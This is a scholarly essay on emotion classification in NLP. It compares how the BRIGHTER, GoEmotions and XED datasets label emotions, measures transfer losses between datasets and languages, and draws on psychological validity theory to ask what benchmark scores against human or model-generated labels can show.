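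They distinguish four possible relationships between the probabilities from two outputs, p(A) and p(B). Two of the formulas use the log-odds, L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is .50 and negative when p is lower. The probabilities in the last column are invented.

| Relationship | Formula | B's probabilities if A gives three texts .10, .30 and .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept equivalence | L(p(B)) = L(p(A)) + b | .45, .76, .88 (b = 2) |
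| Positive affine equivalence | L(p(B)) = a × L(p(A)) + b, with a above 0 | .08, .58, .88 (a = 2, b = 2) |
| Nonlinear monotonic equivalence | p(B) = g(p(A)), where g always increases | .40, .41, .95 |
| Ordering divergence | No increasing g fits | .60, .20, .40 |

Under intercept equivalence, two outputs differ by a constant. Under affine equivalence, they may also differ in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A monotonic relationship allows the spacing between scores to differ unevenly. In all three cases the outputs put the texts in the same order, so a conversion can reconcile them. Under ordering divergence, the outputs rank some texts differently, as two thermometers might rank places differently if one were sometimes in the sun, and converting the scores can't reconcile them.

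### Fear and surprise

On the 2,765 BRIGHTER test texts, the BRIGHTER output marked 70.8% as fearful, while the GoEmotions output marked 7.6%. Yet the two outputs ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of .897 (1 would be identical order). They therefore differ mainly in how fearful a text must be to get the label.

Much of this kind of mismatch comes from how often each label occurs in the training data. A classifier trained on few examples of fear gives it low probabilities. If 2% of the texts in one dataset and 50% in another carry the label, the difference in log-odds is about 3.9, and adding that to the log-odds of a .10 probability raises the probability to .85. Öhman and Koufakou applied this correction to all 30 comparisons, using only the label frequencies in the training data. It roughly halved the average gap between two outputs' probabilities, from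 .193 to .096. An intercept fitted to the outputs' own scores reduced the gap to .076, and the most flexible monotonic conversion reduced it to .069.

Most of the other comparisons also showed similar rankings. The average rank correlation was .756, and only three of the 30 were below .50.

The XED and BRIGHTER outputs agreed least on surprise, with a rank correlation of only .329 on BRIGHTER texts. The XED output's rankings from different training runs correlated at .848 on average, so unstable training doesn't explain the disagreement. The sentence "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise on the XED output and the 5th on the BRIGHTER output. "After we moved, they stopped immediately" ranked near the 16th percentile on the XED output and the 89th on the BRIGHTER output.

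The BRIGHTER guidelines may explain the second sentence. They define surprise as expressions of "astonishment or unexpected events", so a plain report of something unexpected can qualify. XED raters saw isolated lines of dialogue, in which surprise may more often take the form of an exclamation. Öhman (2021), in *Emotion Annotation*, cites earlier work suggesting that surprise is often clear only from the surrounding sentences, and notes that the makers of another dataset dropped the category because it was too noisy.

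Where the two outputs disagree strongly, BRIGHTER's gold labels mostly match the BRIGHTER output. Of the 103 texts in the top quarter of the BRIGHTER output's ranking and the bottom quarter of the XED output's, 64% carry the surprise label, compared with 29% of all the test texts. Of the texts ranked the opposite way, one in 28 does. But this shows only that the BRIGHTER output learned what BRIGHTER's raters call surprise. A test on subtitles would presumably favour the XED output.

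### Moving a model to another dataset

Öhman and Koufakou also trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on the other two, because a researcher who downloads a classifier doesn't get a model with three outputs. They measured each model's discrimination, meaning how well its scores separated texts that carry a label from texts that don't. Transferred models had 55.3% less discrimination overall than models trained on the target dataset, and 81.7% less for surprise. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores can't recover this loss.

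Agreement between the shared model's outputs was a poor predictor of how much discrimination a model lost when transferred to another dataset. The rank correlation was at least .70 in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but in 15 of those 23 the transferred model lost at least half of its discrimination. One likely reason is that the shared model had trained on texts from all three datasets, while the transferred model had not trained on the new kind of text.

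Some transfer failures shrink when the model's cut-offs are tuned on the new dataset. On BRIGHTER, the XED model had an F1 of .023 with its own cut-offs and .562 with cut-offs tuned on BRIGHTER texts, compared with .702 for BRIGHTER's own model. On GoEmotions, however, new cut-offs left the XED model's F1 at .17, compared with .57 for GoEmotions' own model.

*The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, across 48 English and German datasets. It tests a model trained on one dataset on another, and reports its macro-F1 as a percentage of the score of a model trained on the second. The median was 65% when both datasets contained the same kind of text, such as tweets, and 53% when they didn't.

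Models that predict valence and arousal kept 86% to 90% of their score, which seems to favour scales over named emotions. But part of that advantage comes from Klinger's use of a correlation to score the scales. A correlation doesn't change if every prediction is a point too high, whereas F1 depends on where the cut-off falls.

Training on several datasets at once has raised scores in some cases but not in others. Koufakou, Nieves and Peller (2024), in *Towards a new Benchmark for Emotion Detection in NLP*, merged eleven English datasets under a common list of emotions. Training on the merged data raised macro-F1 by 9 to 19 points on six of them and made almost no difference on the other five. The largest gain was on enISEAR, whose 1,001 event descriptions are too few to train a good model alone. When Öhman and Koufakou pooled the labels of their three datasets, scores fell from .713 to .672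 on BRIGHTER and from .468 to .418 on GoEmotions. Giving each dataset its own output restored the BRIGHTER score and recovered a little of the loss on GoEmotions. Extra data can probably make up for mismatched labels when a dataset is small, but a large dataset has less to gain.

### Which year was more surprising

To see whether the choice of training data could change a study's conclusion, Öhman and Koufakou scored two collections of English tweets that none of their models had trained on, 6,837 from 2016 and 4,144 from 2017. They converted each output's scores to percentile ranks across both collections to remove differences in scale, then compared the averages.

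| Output | Difference in average surprise rank, 2016 minus 2017 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER | +.024 | +.012 to +.036 |
| GoEmotions | −.003 | −.014 to +.009 |
| XED | −.015 | −.026 to −.004 |

A researcher using the BRIGHTER output would conclude that the 2016 tweets showed more surprise, and one using the XED output would conclude that they showed less. The human raters' labels don't show which conclusion is right, because surprise was almost equally common in the two collections.

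The reversal is real, but it is small and appears only in the ranks. The differences are only about two percentile points, and surprise was the only one of the five emotions for which two outputs gave clearly opposite results. The average raw probability of surprise was higher for 2016 on all three outputs, though by just .001 on XED and GoEmotions. A few tweets with high scores can raise the average even if the typical tweet ranks lower, so the direction of the difference depends on the summary statistic as well as on the training data.

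### Where the differences come from

Öhman and Koufakou acknowledge that their design shows the outputs differ, but not whether the cause is the guidelines, the meaning of the labels or the kind of text. Each dataset has its own combination of these, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes, though there is some evidence about each.

Raters' perspective probably explains little of the mismatch between these three datasets, since all three record the writer's or speaker's emotion. Perspective matters more when datasets differ in whose emotion they record. One dataset of news headlines in Klinger's comparison has separate labels for the people in the story and for readers. When tested on readers' emotions, a model trained on the emotions of people in the story scored 49% as high as the model trained on readers' emotions. When both were tested on the emotions of people in the story,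 the reader model scored 37% as high as the other. The headlines were the same, so the kind of text can't explain the drop. But even the model trained on readers' emotions predicted them poorly, with a macro-F1 of .17. When Klinger trained a general model on many datasets, specifying whose emotion each label described raised its average score only from .514 to .526.

The kind of text has a larger effect. Judging by Klinger's medians of 65% and 53%, a model loses about 35 points even when the kind of text stays the same, and about 12 more when it changes. The 35 points must come from other differences, such as the raters, the label lists and the topics. This division is rough, because the makers of datasets with the same kind of text may also have labelled them in similar ways.

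The different label lists are an obvious possible explanation for the gap in fear. GoEmotions has a separate category for nervousness, while BRIGHTER's definition of fear includes anxiety and apprehension. Öhman and Koufakou therefore combined the GoEmotions outputs for fear and nervousness and compared the result with BRIGHTER's fear output. The average gap stayed at .517 with one way of combining them and fell only to .507 with another. Nervousness is rare in GoEmotions, so the model probably gives it low probabilities too, and adding two low probabilities doesn't get close to 71%.

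Leaving out a category can still change how raters use the adjacent ones. Öhman reports that when experts relabelled part of XED as positive, negative, neutral or other, they chose neutral for most of the lines that the original raters had marked as anticipation. Öhman suggests that when a list has no category for something like suspense, raters put it in adjacent categories. XED raters also often marked anger and anticipation together, and Öhman and colleagues think many of these lines are threats, which are common in films. A model that learned anticipation from threats would be poor at detecting when people are looking forward to something.

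The aggregation rule affects how common a label is. Suppose three in ten readers would see fear in a text, all at moderate strength (2 on BRIGHTER's scale). With three raters and a rule that requires two votes, the text gets the label 22% of the time. With eight raters, close to the average for English BRIGHTER, the text needs three votes to bring its average strength above 0.5, and it gets the label 45% of the time. Label frequency therefore depends on the choice of texts, what raters count as fear and the aggregation rule, so it is not a separate cause of mismatch.

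Öhman and Koufakou also tested whether aggregation does harm by discarding information. In about a tenth of the BRIGHTER texts, individual raters had chosen opposing emotions that don't appear in the final labels. Transferred models made larger errors on those texts, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared texts with identical final labels. So the lost disagreement doesn't explain the poor transfer, although the test didn't measure the effect of the voting threshold.

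### Emotion words in other languages

Labels can also differ in meaning between languages, because languages divide up emotions differently. According to Öhman, a concept may exist in only one language, and two emotions that one language separates may share a word in another. BRIGHTER reports a related problem with Algerian Arabic, where raters had to be told that a complex emotion such as bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness.

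Even words with a standard translation can differ in tone. The PANAS, a widely used questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, counts shame and guilt as negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance* explains that people in collectivist cultures see these emotions somewhat positively, as signs of self-reflection and self-improvement. A later international version leaves out items whose meaning varies between cultures.

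XED offers a rare chance to compare labels for the same lines in two languages, because it uses film subtitles, which exist in many translations. Öhman and colleagues copied the English raters' labels onto the matching Finnish lines and compared them with Finnish raters' labels. The average kappa was .44, with joy highest at .65. They conclude that copied labels differ from human labels about as much as human raters differ from one another. That may be right, but the .44 combines ordinary disagreement between raters with any effect of translation or language. Separating the two would require a second group of English raters to label the same lines. A Finnish model trained on copied labels scored .45, compared with .51 for one trained on Finnish raters' labels.

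For 30 other languages, XED has only copied labels. Researchers can use them to train a classifier in a language with no emotion data, but can't use them to test whether its speakers would see the same emotions, because copying the labels assumes they would.

BRIGHTER has the opposite limitation. Fluent speakers labelled its texts, but the type of text differs between languages. The Yoruba set consists of news, the Algerian Arabic set comes from a novel, and the English set includes personal stories. If fear is more common in one set than in another, the reason could equally be the culture or the type of text. The label lists also differ, since the English set has no disgust label and the Afrikaans set has no surprise label.

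The effect on transfer can be large. Muhammad and colleagues trained a multilingual model, RemBERT, on all but one of the languages in a family and tested it on the remaining one. It scored .38 on English, compared with .71 when trained on English, and .47 on German, compared with .64 when trained on German. On Swedish, the two scores were almost the same (.51 and .52). In Klinger's comparison, models kept 47% to 48% of the target model's score between English and German. These losses also reflect differences in the kind of text and in how well the models handle each language, so they don't measure how differently the speakers understand fear.

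*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) presents a benchmark of emotional responses that differ between cultures. It reports 326 cases of embarrassment in its Japanese texts, compared with an average of about 207 across languages, and attributes such differences to cultural norms. Norms are a plausible cause, but the Japanese count could also be higher because of how the texts were chosen, or because the Japanese word for embarrassment has a broader meaning than its equivalents in other languages.

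### Tracking emotion in a population

A health agency estimating what share of people are afraid during an epidemic could get 8% or 71% from the same posts, depending on which dataset its classifier was trained on. Neither figure is a safe estimate, and a larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without changing what the classifier labels as fear.

One of the datasets that Koufakou and colleagues merged contains essays that people in the UK wrote about COVID-19 between 2020 and 2022, in which the most common emotion was anxiety. The researchers counted anxiety as fear, but the score on these essays stayed at .46 when they also trained on the other ten datasets. They think that the worry and anxiety in the essays don't correspond well to the emotions in the other datasets. An agency has to decide whether it wants to track worry about a relative's health or only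 fright, and then check that fear is labelled the same way in its training data.

Comparisons are safer than absolute levels if the classifier ranks texts sensibly. If an agency uses one classifier throughout and the kind of post doesn't change, a constant error in scale won't by itself create a rise in measured fear. But people write differently during a crisis, and platforms gain and lose users. If the share of posts that are news headlines rises, the fear score may change even if nobody is more or less afraid.

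Researchers can correct some of these errors by having raters label a small sample of the posts they are studying. Öhman and Koufakou found that fitting an intercept to labelled target texts removed about 72% of the extra error in a transferred model's probabilities. About 50 labelled texts worked nearly as well as a full set for XED, but rare emotions in GoEmotions needed more because a small sample often contained no examples of them. Automatic corrections that used no target labels made the errors slightly worse.

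Another check is to run the same analysis with several classifiers. Klinger studied the opening messages of 477,000 English conversations with chat assistants in one collection and 777,000 in another. The classifier's macro-F1 was only .35 on 300 hand-labelled texts from the case studies. People asking for personal advice came across as less certain about their situation than people asking for code or information, in both collections and with all four versions of the model. In the first collection, the differences Klinger found in how responsible and how much in control the writers felt were small and changed sign between versions.

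## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Researchers who use a classifier to measure emotion usually cite its benchmark score to justify trusting it. A score of .55 on GoEmotions measures how well the classifier's labels matched the recorded answers, and the claim that the classifier recognises emotion is an interpretation of that score. Psychologists were arguing about such interpretations long before emotion classifiers existed, because many of their tests are also meant to measure things nobody can observe directly.

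### Validity theory

An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks wants to predict how well they will work, and can check the scores against work records, which serve as the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities that have no fully adequate criterion, such as proneness to anxiety, and calls them constructs.

One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating but not to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation becomes more credible if, for instance, the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness and barely correlate with career aims.

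In another example, a psychologist suspects that people who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl point out that counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the test or the psychiatrist was wrong. The same is true when a model labels a comment as annoyance and the answer key lists joy.

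Samuel Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so the same GoEmotions score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. He describes two main threats to validity. A test can cover too little of the construct, as GoEmotions does if the construct is emotion in writing generally, because it contains only short Reddit comments in English. Factors irrelevant to the construct can also lower or raise scores. A missing photograph makes a comment harder to label, which has nothing to do with skill at reading emotion. An encoder trained on labels from the same 82 raters has an advantage, like a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test.

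*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. An emotion benchmark would then be valid only if an ability to recognise emotion exists and models with more of it score higher because of it. A correlation between the scores and something else would not be enough.

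Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computing. Their examples include COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some reoffenders are never arrested, and some people who are arrested are innocent, so the definition relies on an assumption that needs testing. A gold label also stands in for something else, which is easy to forget once the label is in a spreadsheet.

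For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half (53.4%) of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise builders to score subjective labels in a way that reflects their variability, instead of relying on one combined answer or an exact match. At least 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for some of their scoring. The experts' own judgments also varied, with an average agreement of .52, after correction for chance, when two of them reviewed the same article.

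### The sceptical argument

A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match an answer key, so it supports a claim only as far as the key reflects what the claim is about. In most emotion benchmarks, the key records what a few readers perceived, combined by a vote or a similar rule. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce those readers' perceptions, not that it recognises emotion.

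The step about answer keys is true of GoEmotions and BRIGHTER. The step about scores needs qualifying, because a key with many errors can still be informative, as a weather forecast can. The conclusion depends heavily on what "recognises emotion" means. If a message expresses anger whenever suitable readers would take it as angry, readers' perceptions are the right test, and the sceptic can only object that there were too few readers or the wrong ones. If recognising anger means knowing that the writer is angry, the sceptic's objection is much more serious.

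The argument also applies to any psychological test that uses human judgment as its criterion. Cronbach and Meehl took that as a reason to collect several kinds of evidence. People draw at least four different conclusions from emotion scores, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

### That a model matches its raters

A benchmark score shows, almost by definition, how well a model matches the test set's combined labels. This result is limited because it covers only texts selected in the same way as the test set, and a combined label may be one that no single rater gave.

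The "raters" may also be a language model. Emotion datasets in current use get their answers from quite different sources:

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Rule for the key |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (2020, still in use) | Three to five readers | Labels with at least two votes |
| BRIGHTER (2025) | Two or more readers, often three | Two votes and an average strength above 0.5 on the 0-to-3 scale |
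| The 2026 SemEval competition on valence and arousal | The writers | Each writer's own rating |
| 10,000 Polish texts (2025) | The language model DeepSeek-V3 | Majority of three runs |

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) made their Polish answer key by asking DeepSeek-V3 which emotions each text evokes and whether it has qualities such as "trustworthy", for a total of 24 labels. They then trained smaller models on the majority answers and scored them against other answers from DeepSeek-V3. The best of these models, PLLuM-8B, had an F1 of .96 on "understandable" and .43 on "calm". These scores measure how well PLLuM-8B imitates DeepSeek-V3. The score on "understandable" would be just as high if DeepSeek-V3 applied that label oddly but consistently.

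Langner and colleagues had two people check 200 of the texts. The two agreed at .79, measured as the F1 of one person's labels against the other's. DeepSeek-V3's combined answers agreed with theirs at .82 and .80, so by this measure the model is about as close to each person as they are to each other. But for most of these texts the two people were correcting labels that DeepSeek-V3 had already filled in, which probably raised all three figures. In a small trial in which they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer. DeepSeek-V3's separate runs agreed with one another at .93, which shows that the model is consistent but not that its labels are correct.

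Answer keys like this one bias comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3 would get an excellent score on the Polish texts because it wrote the answers, and a model trained on its outputs would have a smaller advantage of the same kind.

### That a model matches readers in general

Raters are a sample of all the people who might read a text. A small sample limits the score that even a perfect predictor of readers' views can get.

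Suppose 70% of readers would see annoyance in each text of a test set. Two random readers both see it 49% of the time (.7 × .7) and neither does 9% of the time (.3 × .3), so they agree on 58% of texts. If three raters decide the answer key by majority vote, the key is "annoyance" for 78% of texts, because all three see it (.343) or exactly two do (3 × .7 × .7 × .3 = .441). A model that always answers "annoyance" therefore scores 78%, while another random reader matches the key only 61% of the time (.7 × .784 + .3 × .216).

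| Raters per text | Model that always gives the popular answer | Another reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 15 | 95% | 68% |

In this version, the model can give the popular answer without reading the texts, since that answer is always "annoyance". But the figures would be the same if, for half of the texts, only 30% of readers saw annoyance and the popular answer was "no annoyance". The model would then have to tell the two kinds of text apart.

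The model scores higher than the human reader in every row because each reader departs from the popular answer on 30% of texts and the model never does. With three raters, the model is marked wrong on 22% of texts because most of the raters happened to choose something other than the popular answer. A better model could recover those points only by learning something about the particular raters, but adding raters could also recover them. A small panel introduces little error where readers largely agree. If 95% of readers see gratitude, the majority vote of three raters will record it 99% of the time.

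A model can agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other, contrary to a common belief in machine learning. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this with simulated raters in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two raters labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. Over 100 repetitions, the raters' average F1 with each other was .58, while a simple model trained on their labels averaged .67 with them.

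Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the two raters different thresholds, varied how randomly they answered, made some models answer randomly too, and withheld from some models information that the raters used. The model still beat the agreement between raters in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the raters had. Missing information is probably the main concern for emotion labelling, where a reader may understand a joke or a local expression that a model does not.

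So a model can score higher than the rate at which people agree, but a small panel still limits its score. A model that "outperforms humans" on such a benchmark therefore hasn't necessarily read the texts better than people can. In the example, the model scores 78% and a reader 61%, even though the model doesn't understand any text better than the 70% of readers who see annoyance.

The limit on F1 for rare emotions can be just as low. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments look fearful to 60% of readers and the other 950 look fearful to 2%. With three raters and a two-vote rule, the answer key will mark about 32 of the 50 comments as fearful and one of the rest. A model that flags exactly the 50 comments that most readers find fearful gets about 32 hits, 18 false alarms and one miss, for an F1 of .78. Disagreement among raters must account for part of the gap between the best GoEmotions scores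 and 1, but the percentages in this example are invented and can't be used to estimate how much.

Researchers could estimate the highest score that a dataset can support by simulating both the truth and the predictions, as *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes. A classifier that scores above a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise. The method led to the conclusion that a commonly used dataset for detecting controversy was exhausted, and that researchers needed more data to tell techniques apart. GoEmotions includes each rater's labels, so researchers could apply the same method to it.

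The 95% in the last row of the table also depends on the 15 people being a random sample of the readers the claim is about, not people from one research group or one country.

### Evaluators who preferred GPT-4

Another way to test a model against readers is to show people its labels next to the gold labels and ask which are better. Niu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on three English datasets: ISEAR, the 1990s survey in which students described emotional events; tweets from a 2018 competition with 11 emotions; and GoEmotions. They sampled 500 texts from each, giving more weight to rare emotions, and removed those that GPT-4 had refused to label or had labelled exactly as the dataset did, which left 990 texts.

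The 59 evaluators were native speakers of American English in the United States. For each text, they saw the human labels and GPT-4's labels in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 7 how accurately each set reflected the writer's emotion, then chose the set they agreed with more. GPT-4's labels got 62% of the votes, and 53 of the 59 evaluators chose them more often than the human labels.

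| | ISEAR | Tweets | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for GPT-4's labels | 61% | 58% | 66% |
| Dataset's labels rated 1 to 3 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4's labels rated 1 to 3 | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| Dataset's labels rated 7, "totally accurate" | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-4's labels rated 7, "totally accurate" | 25% | 26% | 35% |

The same team had earlier scored GPT-4 against the datasets' labels and found it about as good as small models trained on them. Niu and colleagues conclude that scoring language models against human labels tends to underestimate the models. That is probably right for GoEmotions, where a vote can leave a label that no rater would have given alone, as with the comment about waiting since September. A coherent answer from GPT-4 is likely to look better than such a label.

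A preference for GPT-4's labels still doesn't show that they are accurate, because the evaluators worked from the same text as the original raters, and their votes add a second panel's opinion to the first. The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. Among texts with three confident votes, they were unanimous on 40.5%. If each vote had gone to GPT-4 with a probability of .62, whatever the text, they would have been unanimous on 29% (.62³ + .38³). Their preference for GPT-4's labels therefore seems to be mostly a general tendency, with less agreement about which particular texts it got right.

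The ISEAR result is the clearest warning. In that dataset, the label is the emotion that the writer set out to describe. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's label to the writer's in 61% of votes, although they had just answered a question about the writer's emotion. Some of the writers had probably felt both emotions, so the evaluators weren't always wrong. But their preference is evidence of what readers find plausible, and it can't show that the model was right about the writer.

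The preference may also depend on the evaluators. Chochlakis et al. asked six of their colleagues to compare gold labels for the 2018 tweets with ordinary predictions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found no significant preference for the models. Six people of similar age and background could easily miss a preference as mild as the 58% that Niu et al. found on tweets, so the two results don't really conflict.

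### That a model knows what writers feel

Adding more readers doesn't correct an error that readers share. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles would still be too high.

Readers' errors about writers are partly systematic, as when all five readers missed the pride in the funeral description. GPT-4 makes systematic errors too. On ISEAR, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 labelled 260 descriptions of anger as sadness and only 27 descriptions of sadness as anger. On GoEmotions the counts were closer and the second error was more common, so a user can't fix the problem by applying the same correction everywhere.

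A model's score against readers' labels can leave wide uncertainty about how often it identifies the writer's emotion. Suppose that a key based on readers' labels gives each text one emotion and matches the writer on 50% of texts, as a single reader did in crowd-enVENT. A model matches the key on 80%. If the key was right on all the texts where the model disagrees with it, the model is right about the writer on only 30%. If the key was wrong on all of them, and the model finds the writer's emotion each time, it is right on 70%. The model's accuracy about the writer could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The sceptical argument is strongest here, although even 30% would be well above chance with thirteen options.

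Cronbach and Meehl's account of the thermometer gives a reason not to treat readers as the final authority. People first had a notion of temperature because some things felt hotter than others, and they took an interest in mercury in a tube only because it rose when things felt hot. But different observers agreed on what the mercury showed, a given material always melted at about the same reading, and physicists eventually had a theory of why mercury expands. The thermometer therefore replaced touch as the standard for temperature.

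A program could in principle come to judge writers' feelings better than the readers whose labels it learned from. Its score against those readers' labels could not show this, because it would lose a point every time it was right and they were wrong. A thermometer graded by how well it matched people's sense of touch would lose points for the same reason. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, as it did for temperature. It could include reports the writers give of their feelings soon after writing, and what they go on to do. For example, a program that labels customers as angry should predict which ones will cancel their accounts better than a count of rude words does.

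Scores against writers' own labels are better evidence that a model knows what people feel. The models that Li and colleagues tested matched those labels better than strangers did, but a macro-F1 of .40 is still far too low to support that claim.

### That one model beats another

Defenders of gold labels can accept nearly all of the points above and still argue that flawed labels may be good enough for most benchmark users, who only want to know which of two models is better. If a racetrack is ten metres too long, the runners' times are wrong but the faster runner still wins.

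The example with three raters shows when the reply works. Let a be the share of texts on which a model gives the popular answer, and suppose that its lapses have nothing to do with the texts on which the raters voted against the wider readership. Its expected score is then

score = .784 × a + .216 × (1 − a) = .216 + .568 × a

A model that always gives the popular answer scores 78%, one that does so on 90% of texts scores 73%, and one that does so on 80% scores 67%. The scores rank the models correctly, but the gaps are a little over half their true size, so a real lead is easier to miss. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a mathematical version of the defence, proving that accuracy on combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the true answers. The three models in the example are also more accurate than their scores.

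A benchmark score can mislead when the model's errors are related to errors in the answer key. If both label a cheer as anger, the model earns a point for a mistake, which inflates its score. Fine-tuned models are likely to share errors with the key because the same people often label both the training and test data. Suppose that half of the 22% of texts on which the raters departed from the popular answer reflected a shared habit, such as reading swearing as anger. A model that had learned this habit and otherwise gave the popular answer would score 89%, 11 points more than a model that always gave the popular answer, even though it would be worse at predicting how readers in general label the texts.

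There is some evidence that changing the labels changes which model scores highest. Niu and colleagues removed every GoEmotions comment for which GPT-4's labels and the gold labels did not overlap, which cut the training set from 42,287 comments to 16,592. They trained BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on both the full and the filtered training sets, then tested every model on the full test set and on one filtered the same way.

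| Model and training set | F1 on all test comments | F1 on filtered test comments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, all comments | .472 | .578 |
| BERT, filtered comments | .442 | .620 |
| DistilBERT, filtered comments | .436 | .588 |
| DistilBERT, all comments | .434 | .526 |

BERT trained on the full training set ranks first on the full test but third on the filtered one, behind even the smaller model. The results also depend on the metric, since BERT's recall averaged over the emotions was higher on both tests when it was trained on the filtered set.

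The table shows that a three-point lead on GoEmotions can reverse after a defensible change to the answer key. It doesn't show which BERT model is better at reading emotion. The same GPT-4 filter shaped both the training set and the test set, so the models that score best on the filtered test may only be closer to GPT-4's way of labelling. Filtering also removes hard and ambiguous comments along with the mislabelled ones.

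Scoring models against the share of raters who chose each label, instead of against a single label, can also change how they rank. On the Hemingway passages, classifiers trained on hard targets did better on F1, while those trained on soft targets did better on cross-entropy. But both of these cases compare small classifiers that differ in their training labels. A more useful test for people choosing between current language models would score several of them on one emotion dataset, both against the combined labels and against the individual ratings. If the ranking stayed the same, the defence of gold labels would be much stronger.

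Even a stable ranking on one dataset wouldn't establish that the top model is better at recognising emotion. GPT-6 Luna, for example, lost to two fine-tuned encoders on GoEmotions but beat them on BRIGHTER. Psychologists check whether a test measures the intended construct by looking for convergent evidence, that tests of the same construct rank people alike, and discriminant evidence, that tests of different constructs rank them less alike.

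*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed about as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so it may largely measure reasoning. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept.

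Desai and colleagues warn that a weak correlation between two benchmarks may mean that one benchmark is invalid, or that both are valid for different versions of the concept. The second explanation is worth taking seriously for emotion, since a test of what writers feel and a test of what readers perceive should rank some models differently.

The same check on emotion would compare how models rank on GoEmotions, on BRIGHTER and on a dataset labelled by the writers themselves. It would also need a test in the same format without emotion, such as choosing topics for Reddit comments from a list of 28. If the topic test ranked the models in the same order as GoEmotions, the GoEmotions ranking would probably depend heavily on general skill with Reddit slang and long lists of labels. If the topic test gave a different order and the emotion rankings agreed with one another, there would be much stronger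 evidence that the leading model recognises emotion better than the others.
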